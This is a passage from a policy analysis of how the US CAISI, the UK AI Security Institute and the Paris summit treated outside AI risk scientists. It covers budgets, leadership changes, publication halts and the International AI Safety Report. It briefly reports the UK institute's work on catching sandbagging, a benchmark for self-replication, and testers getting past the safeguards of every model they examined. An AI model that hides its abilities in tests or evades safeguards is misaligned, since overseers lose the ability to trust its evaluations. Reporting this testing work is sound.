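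The restrictions on speech may matter more to risk scientists. Members may describe their role only in a paragraph NIST wrote, and NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against those who go further. It also asks members to submit drafts of anything they plan to publish elsewhere, such as an op-ed, for clearance. NIST probably means articles about the consortium, because the request comes in a passage on publicity, but it doesn't say so. If the request covers other writing too, a scientist who values speaking freely as much as Hinton does probably wouldn't accept it, though a laboratory that measures biological risks might not mind.

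Members can still work on early drafts of standards. One task group writes "zero drafts", preliminary versions that then go through a process led by the private sector. The final wording depends partly on that process, to which companies can presumably send more people than universities can. In 2023 NIST wanted members to help develop guidance on the safety of powerful general-purpose models and on red teaming. Of the six new groups, only the one on chemical and biological security is clearly about a severe risk.

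### Taking a staff post

Paul Christiano, who sat on the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023, was the American centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. So a prominent risk scientist held a senior post there more than a year after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. Transformer also reported a widespread view that the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for a lot of AI safety work, so its coverage of the centre may be sympathetic.

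The director's job was much less secure. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI in April 2026. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February, after Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

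Straight Arrow News states that Burns lost the job over his ties to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says more cautiously that some officials felt the feud was the reason. The cautious version is safer. Nobody quoted in these reports suggests that Burns's views on AI risk were the problem.

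His removal could still affect outside scientists, because many people qualified to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. But officials kept Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, so they seem to have objected to one company rather than to everyone with that background.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had not explained why. His departure left the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who runs NIST, also became the centre's acting director. By 8 November, the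 centre had still not found a permanent leader and other staff had left, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Scientists inside the centre did not have much influence either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer reported that Fall received a technical briefing and that his office seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but that the tests had little effect on the decision. The people who influenced the decision were the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, along with David Sacks and several business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's scientists.

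### The budget

Money limits how many scientists the centre can hire. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 and said the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The figures are roughly consistent, since Transformer included half of a $10 million government loan that the centre received for two years, and both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

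Transformer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may also have found some, since companies choose what these documents include and it may have shared its findings privately. But scientists who want their work to change a model before release have better evidence that they could do this at the British institute.

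In late June 2026 a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

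### Reading the evaluations

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. CAISI kept testing models internally. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, some officials saw the halt in publishing as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing. The White House had also made CAISI remove a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

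Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, the Associated Press reported. By then the halt was about two months old.

It was also incomplete. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that the Wilson Center found must have come after the June instruction, because the Chinese company Moonshot did not release the model until mid-July. Either officials made an exception for a Chinese model or they applied the instruction loosely.

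How much scientists lost depends on which reports would otherwise have appeared. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so outside scientists with enough computing power can test those models themselves. NDTV also noted that CAISI had revealed little about its methods, which would have made its results hard to check.

Test results for closed American models would be harder to replace. Outsiders can use those models only on the companies' terms, while CAISI tests some of them before release. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers as a civilian agency, and that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

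In July the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. This is weaker evidence that officials were sidelining the centre, because the list did include its parent, the Commerce Department. The programme also has little to do with outside risk scientists unless they work on cybersecurity.

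### Reporting to the White House

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name reflected the president's vocabulary, as Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST has also retitled a general AI page from 2017 *Super intelligence*. Risk scientists use the word for AI far more capable than people, so they could easily mistake the change for a shift toward their views.

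That month The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary, the official reason was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

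In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

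Some evidence supports the critics' view. White House officials had removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped publications while the centre formally answered to the Commerce Department. But this formal separation from the White House had not protected the centre, so the new arrangement may change less than critics expect.

It is also reasonable to hope that the centre will become more prominent, since its tests had so little influence in June. More money seems less likely in the short term, because Congress sets the budget. Even a more influential CAISSI would help outside scientists only if its staff listened to them or published again. White House officials have less reason to do either than staff at a civilian testing body inside a standards agency.

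### What the new name changed

Several losses came before the June 2025 renaming, so it could not have caused them. Kelly had announced her departure and NIST had rewritten its partners' agreement months earlier, and the institute was already short of money in 2024. NIST (2026) cited Trump's January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan as its reasons for giving the consortium a new scope.

Lutnick's list of tasks probably mattered more than the new name. If he had kept the old name and issued the same list, the centre would have tested much the same models for the same dangers. The new name may have discouraged some scientists from applying for jobs there, but that would be hard to show without figures on who applied before and after.

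Burns probably lost his job because of the Anthropic dispute, and nobody has publicly explained Fall's departure. The halt in publishing reports affected far more outside scientists than either departure. The officials behind the halt wanted tighter control because models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. Scientists had warned of this risk, and they lost access to the reports partly because the White House had begun to take it seriously.

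## Did the UK institute's change from safety to security shut scientists out?

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name nearly four months before Lutnick did so in Washington. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. Since then, researchers who study cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control have gained funding, and the prime minister has listened to them. Researchers who study bias lost their place in the institute's work on the day of the announcement. Labour has not delivered the law on frontier developers that it promised in 2024.

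### What Kyle announced

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

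Loss of control was missing from the examples. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, understandably but mistakenly concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok. Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control".

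Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Kyle's department, DSIT, had told Onwurah shortly before the Paris summit that the institute had hosted the report's secretariat. So Kyle was using outside scientists' work to explain why the institute he had just renamed should keep studying loss of control.

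Kyle also told Onwurah that his department would handle the work on bias through its AI assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. AI assurance means checking that organisations are adopting AI responsibly, and the challenge funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. This gave bias researchers some government money to apply for, but probably not the chance to test frontier models from inside a public body.

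### Had the focus always been security?

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) called security risks the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, the change did not shut any scientists out.

They were partly right, since national security officials had held three of the seven seats on the original taskforce's advisory board. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had described a broader mission of building "sociotechnical infrastructure", which covers how people and institutions use AI as well as what models can do. Meyer reported that Sunak had also asked the institute to look at the manipulation of public opinion and at bias in systems for transport and emergency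 services. According to Meyer, the institute had invited grant applications on these subjects, and people who applied could reasonably disagree with Hogarth.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, made the main case against the narrower remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that governments must deal with national security risks. According to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the remit, and he worried that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment would be neglected too. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms. Kyle and Birtwistle cited different parts of that report, within days of each other, to support their positions.

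Birtwistle was right about bias but only partly right about other social harms. The institute's director, in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), lists a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, and describes joint research with Google DeepMind on AI's economic effects. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and "societal implications" of AI voices.

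The institute has also awarded 20 grants, totalling about £4 million, for research on AI in systems such as healthcare and energy grids (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). These grants are weaker evidence of what it wanted after the renaming, because it had already been inviting applications on similar subjects.

The government promised funding outside the institute for research on jobs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year to study how AI will change work. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade body techUK, lists £23 million in the October 2026 Budget for a separate AI Economics Institute. The £23 million may include the money HM Treasury promised.

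### Money, staff and grants

The institute's funding grew under its new name. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* reported that it received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending review. Mint's *AI oversight* put its annual budget at about £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, nearly two years of spending at that rate. techUK's Budget submission had asked for an increase, so at least part of the technology industry wanted a better-funded institute, although a testing body without legal powers is fairly easy for companies to support.

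The same Budget set aside £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Scientists who work on biological risks or loss of control therefore gained potential employers besides AISI.

AISI still describes some of its work as safety, and now calls itself the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research". Security officials did become more prominent in its leadership. Adam Beaumont, interim director in late 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to the *AI Security Institute* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The same entry describes the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the prime minister's AI adviser, which is a closer connection to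 a head of government than any scientist at CAISI appears to have had.

Outside researchers could also apply for grants of up to £200,000 per project from the £5 million Challenge Fund, which the institute opened in March 2025. The UK government presented the fund as serving national security, public confidence and AI adoption. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that Hogarth named human oversight of autonomous systems among the subjects the fund would support. Scientists worried about loss of control could therefore apply to work on that problem directly.

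A much larger fund, the Alignment Project, followed in July and started with £15 million. It pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's launch announcement. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the project's advisory board included the Turing Award winners Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, as well as Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

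By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million, five times the Challenge Fund's limit, and its first round supported over 60 projects. Transformer noted that the project launched a week after the White House called for similar research in its AI Action Plan. The Wilson Center's review a year later reported no progress on the American interpretability programme, so by then the British institute had done more to fund such research than the US government had.

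Some of the money came from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic was among the first backers. A scientist with one of these grants still fits the definition of an outside AI risk scientist, but is less independent of frontier developers than one funded entirely by public money.

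### What the institute tested and published

Beaumont reported that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Much of the year's work concerned cyber, chemical and biological risks, but the institute also built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to catch sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Both projects matter mainly to people who worry about loss of control. The institute also gives away its testing software, which academics can use without a contract or a security clearance.

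In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which summarised two years of testing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet lists autonomous behaviour and human influence among the report's subjects, along with cyber security, biology and chemistry. In April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and work on why models sometimes act against users' intentions.

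In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. Five months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. Both governments had removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025, so that change doesn't easily explain why they treated the institutes' findings differently.

Members of Parliament sometimes found the institute hard to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

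### Six weeks of uncertain access to models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. This arrangement worked well until late summer 2026. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

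Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", a quotation that Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* repeated. He also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI did test Astra, but his claim could still be true if American officials had seen the model first.

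On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The interruption had lasted about six weeks and never affected every model.

Kyle's renaming did not cause this loss. A British institute with "safety" in its name would have depended on the same companies, and the White House would have made the same request of them. The emphasis on security may even have made the institute more vulnerable to it, because a government that treats a model's cyber skills as a national security matter starts to see a foreign government's testers as a risk as well as a help.

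### Does a security framing lower the standard of proof?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had its own objection to the renaming. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear these systems for use before they were ready, and she wanted their evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle had announced the new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release.

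*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the fuller argument, starting with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, separated the job of experts, who estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, from that of the public, which decides through its representatives and regulators how much of that risk to accept. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people already accept in ordinary life. With such a limit in place, engineers know what level of safety they have to prove.

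There is no agreed limit of this kind for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have used their own judgements instead, and that they justify adopting AI quickly by citing a supposed arms race with China and speculative talk of extinction. In their view, these groups have also lowered the standard of proof by borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the strict methods that gave the terms their meaning.

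Khlaaf and Myers West think people who warn of extinction already have too much say in what counts as safe, so they are not complaining that governments shut such scientists out. Their paper is mostly about American military AI, and it applies to the British institute only if the institute behaves as they describe.

The change has mostly not shut scientists out so far. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. Working more closely with GCHQ and the defence laboratory should make it easier for the institute to recognise a dangerous answer about a weapon. The institute has also not been declaring systems safe. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.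 The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. That position puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is safe, as an engineer in Starr's tradition would.

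Khlaaf's worry about industry is harder to answer. The institute needs the companies' models, runs joint research with them and shares their grant money. People also move between the two sides. In September 2026 Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, who had organised the Bletchley summit and sat on the taskforce's board, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a clear conflict of interest. This doesn't prove that a company has softened a test result, but an outsider would struggle to find out if one had.

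The lack of a limit is also a problem. For example, the institute measures how long its testers need to find a general way around a model's safety rules. In 2025 that time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Nobody has decided how many hours would be enough, and the Trends Report was not meant to make policy recommendations. The institute cannot set a limit by changing its name from safety to security or back, but Parliament could set one or give a regulator the job.

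### The law that did not come

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill more than a year later. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. She replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the Lords praising the institute and complaining in the same speech that the government had "stalled" on binding rules.

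Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The government's update on AI of 7 September still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government had also rejected a "kill switch" for turning off an AI model in an emergency.

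The non-profit ControlAI drafted a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the Commons in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). But it was a private member's bill without government support, and such bills rarely become law.

In his October speech, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed changing a cyber security bill, already before the Lords, to deal with loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

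The institute's findings have affected decisions that don't require a new law. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that, after the institute published the Mythos Preview results in April 2026, two ministers wrote an open letter telling company boards to take cyber security more seriously.

In the clearest case, on 30 November, Burnham read a parliamentary committee the institute's conclusion that, unless something changes, AI could improve faster than people's means of controlling it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". He said he would seek an international agreement on human control of AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards for G20 governments to discuss, and Burnham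 will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

This is much better evidence of influence than Sunak's borrowed phrase in 2023, because Burnham named the scientists' advice as a reason for what he was doing. Another reason was a cyberattack that had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He promised to pass the cyber security bill, but announced no bill that would bind the developers of frontier models.

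## How did the Paris summit and its successor treat the scientists' risk report?

The UK's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair after the Bletchley summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. The French hosts gave it a side event, and the summit's declaration does not mention it. In February 2026, the US government declined to back the second edition, and a summit in New Delhi produced a declaration that contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk".

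### Who writes the report

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts with the first edition. About 30 of them, mostly from universities and non-profits, wrote it. The others were mainly senior advisers, including Hinton and Russell, and members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to the panel. The nominees included officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

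This panel gives the writers a named contact for each of 30 governments, who comments on the text before publication. This is an unusual form of access, and it gives scientists more than the afternoon they would get at a Senate hearing. Its value presumably depends on whom each government nominates. Britain and Canada both nominated chief scientific advisers, who can take a finding to ministers more easily than a professor can.

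AI companies had a smaller role. None of the writers listed a frontier developer as their employer, and Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, is listed as having contributed before she joined Meta. Fourteen companies reviewed the report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu AI, as did 19 civil society groups. OpenAI is not listed as a reviewer.

The contributors also included people who doubt predictions of catastrophe, such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The report says that its experts disagree on questions "minor and major". This partly answers Fisher and Severini's complaint that governments mistake one group's fears for the view of a whole field.

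### What it may say

The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and which techniques reduce those risks. It does not recommend specific policies. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio wrote in his foreword that this independence was important to him. The British government still owns the copyright, and its science department published the first edition in its own research series.

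The ban on recommendations probably helps keep so many governments involved, since China and the United States could both nominate someone in 2024 without committing to anything. But it also lets a government welcome the report and then ignore it without contradicting itself. The ban also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because people on both sides of an argument can fairly cite it, as Kyle and Birtwistle did.

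Before the Paris summit, the French government welcomed the report. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Kyle wrote in a joint foreword that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit. They added, "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety: safety brings trust!"

### The main stage and the side events

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: public-interest AI, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international governance. Safety, which had been in the title of the Bletchley summit, had no theme of its own in Paris and seems to have come under trust.

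Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The article also complains that the organisers relegated Bengio's report to a side event while company executives took the main stage. Transformer is sympathetic to AI safety and the article is an opinion piece, so its tone needs some discounting. But CSIS, a Washington think tank with a broader interest in technology and security, gave a similar account in *France's AI Action Summit*. It found that discussion of AI safety continued "far from the center stage" and that Bengio was "omnipresent" at the side events.

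Around 100 of these events took place over about ten days. The French government organised some, and others were independent. Several dealt with the risks of frontier models, especially loss of control. CSIS wrote that investors and companies were looking for business while everyone else seemed to be having a separate and very lively summit.

The loss of access is hard to measure by attendance. Bletchley had room for about 100 people, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, so there may well have been more risk scientists in Paris. But they had less of the leaders' attention. Ministers at Bletchley attended a scheduled session on loss of control, whereas an official in Paris had to leave the main programme to hear about it.

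The biggest announcements on the main stage were about money. France said it had secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe, of which more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and the Commission was to add €50 billion. These are promises, and it is unclear from either figure how much of the money was new.

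Many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks had done so by the Paris summit, according to CSIS, but in Paris they talked about new products and none presented its framework.

Not all scientists were confined to side events. Fei-Fei Li gave a keynote at the summit, three weeks after the Department of Homeland Security dismissed her and the other members of its AI board. The summit's declaration lists science as the first of its three guiding principles. China used the occasion to launch an AI Safety and Development Association, its answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute. So the organisers had taken severe risk off the main programme without turning against science or scientific advice in general. The researchers who lost their place were those who had little to offer on other subjects.

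The change of American government does not explain this. The co-chairs of the summit's working group on AI governance, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group had been preparing for seven months, which puts its start in mid-2024, before Trump's election. Safety frameworks were one of several subjects it covered, along with technical standards and ethics guidelines. France also wanted investment for its own AI industry, whoever was president of the United States.

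### Vance's speech

Vance told the summit on 11 February that his subject was AI opportunity, and pointed out that an earlier summit had safety in its title. He said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," a line The Spectator put at the top of its report, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance's main target was European regulation, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented the speech that way. In the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four points: American AI would remain the world's best, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would look after workers. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. This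 is a fair objection to some rules, and safety campaigners have to answer it when those companies support the rules.

He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. He compared AI to a sabre he had held that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He warned against holding back, but said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and added that "focus matters".

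Comparing AI to a sabre implies that it is only as dangerous as the person holding it. That fits hackers and hostile states but leaves out loss of control, in which the system itself is the problem. The tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI four months later likewise focused on hackers and hostile states rather than loss of control.

Vance left before von der Leyen spoke. CSIS found this odd, because she too had chosen to talk about optimism and Europe's place in the AI race. Macron, Vance and von der Leyen disagreed about regulation, but all three were mainly there to promote investment.

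### The declaration

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full declaration, which was signed by 58 countries, including China and India, and by the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation. CSIS therefore slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the only risk named as such in the declaration is to "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content. The declaration does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

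Besides severe risks, Bengio's report has chapters on jobs, the environment, market concentration, and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. These are all concerns of the declaration, so the drafters would have found the report useful and could have cited it without taking any position on extinction.

The omission may be innocent, since the declaration lists existing efforts by bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7, while the report began as a commission from one government. The declaration does mention a scientific panel that the UN was planning. By the end of the New Delhi summit a year later, the UN General Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

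Russell called the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". He was reacting to a draft that Transformer had leaked the week before, but the final text was identical. The Council of the EU had also sent the text to member states on 7 February as the version "to be adopted" (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). So nothing that Bengio or anyone else said in Paris could have changed it. A scientist who wanted it to mention severe risk needed to reach its drafters months earlier.

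The preparatory group on governance consisted of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Universities were not a separate category, though some of the civil society groups may have brought academics.

### Why two governments refused to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American reason is known only second-hand; CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly" disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

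Britain and Russell both thought the text avoided serious dangers, though their complaints otherwise had little in common. The Future of Life Institute had also urged countries not to sign, because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. The United States and Britain then did not sign, but their stated reasons do not suggest that the institute influenced them. The American reasons were unrelated to the institute's, and the British spokesperson mentioned national security rather than catastrophe. Britain's actions a year later cast doubt on even that explanation.

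### The case for a broader summit

The French organisers could reasonably argue in their defence that most of the world had no say in the earlier summits. Bletchley had brought together about 30 countries, mostly those with advanced AI, and by CSIS's count the Seoul declaration had only 11 signatories. Countries with few data centres and unreliable electricity have more urgent concerns than whether a future model will escape its operators' control, and the Paris declaration was partly meant to address these. Its signatories agreed to set up a platform for public interest AI, to track AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories, and to support work with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use.

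Breadth made agreement harder, though, and weakened the text, in which CSIS found few concrete actions. Some disappointed European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on UN bodies and other existing forums.

Max Tegmark complained that the Paris summit "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, went further than the organisers. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he agreed with Tegmark's description and welcomed the change.

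In MacCarthy's account, the open letters of 2023 left politicians embarrassed to endorse what he calls science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them. So they adopted "AI safety", a phrase vague enough to cover real dangers while also satisfying the people who feared extinction. As a result, he says, the public associated useful testing with far-fetched scenarios. MacCarthy admires the testing itself and wants governments to keep checking whether models can help people build biological or chemical weapons, attack computer networks or spread disinformation. He also wants bias tested. He thought the United States and Britain should have signed the declaration to confirm that existential risk was off the agenda.

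MacCarthy is right that someone can reject predictions of extinction and still support testing frontier models. His argument may even have helped the institutes by giving sceptical politicians a reason to keep them.

But the Paris declaration did not make the shift towards genuine risks that he wanted and that he says happened. It mentions only one of the risks he considers genuine, disinformation. His evidence for the shift comes mostly from London, where Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit. The summit had set aside weapons and cyberattacks along with extinction, which is roughly what the British spokesperson complained about.

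He also treats loss of control as obviously speculative, which was the point in dispute. The British institute kept working on loss of control under its new name. If hosts drop a subject from a summit because they find it embarrassing, that is not evidence for or against the danger.

### The second edition loses a government

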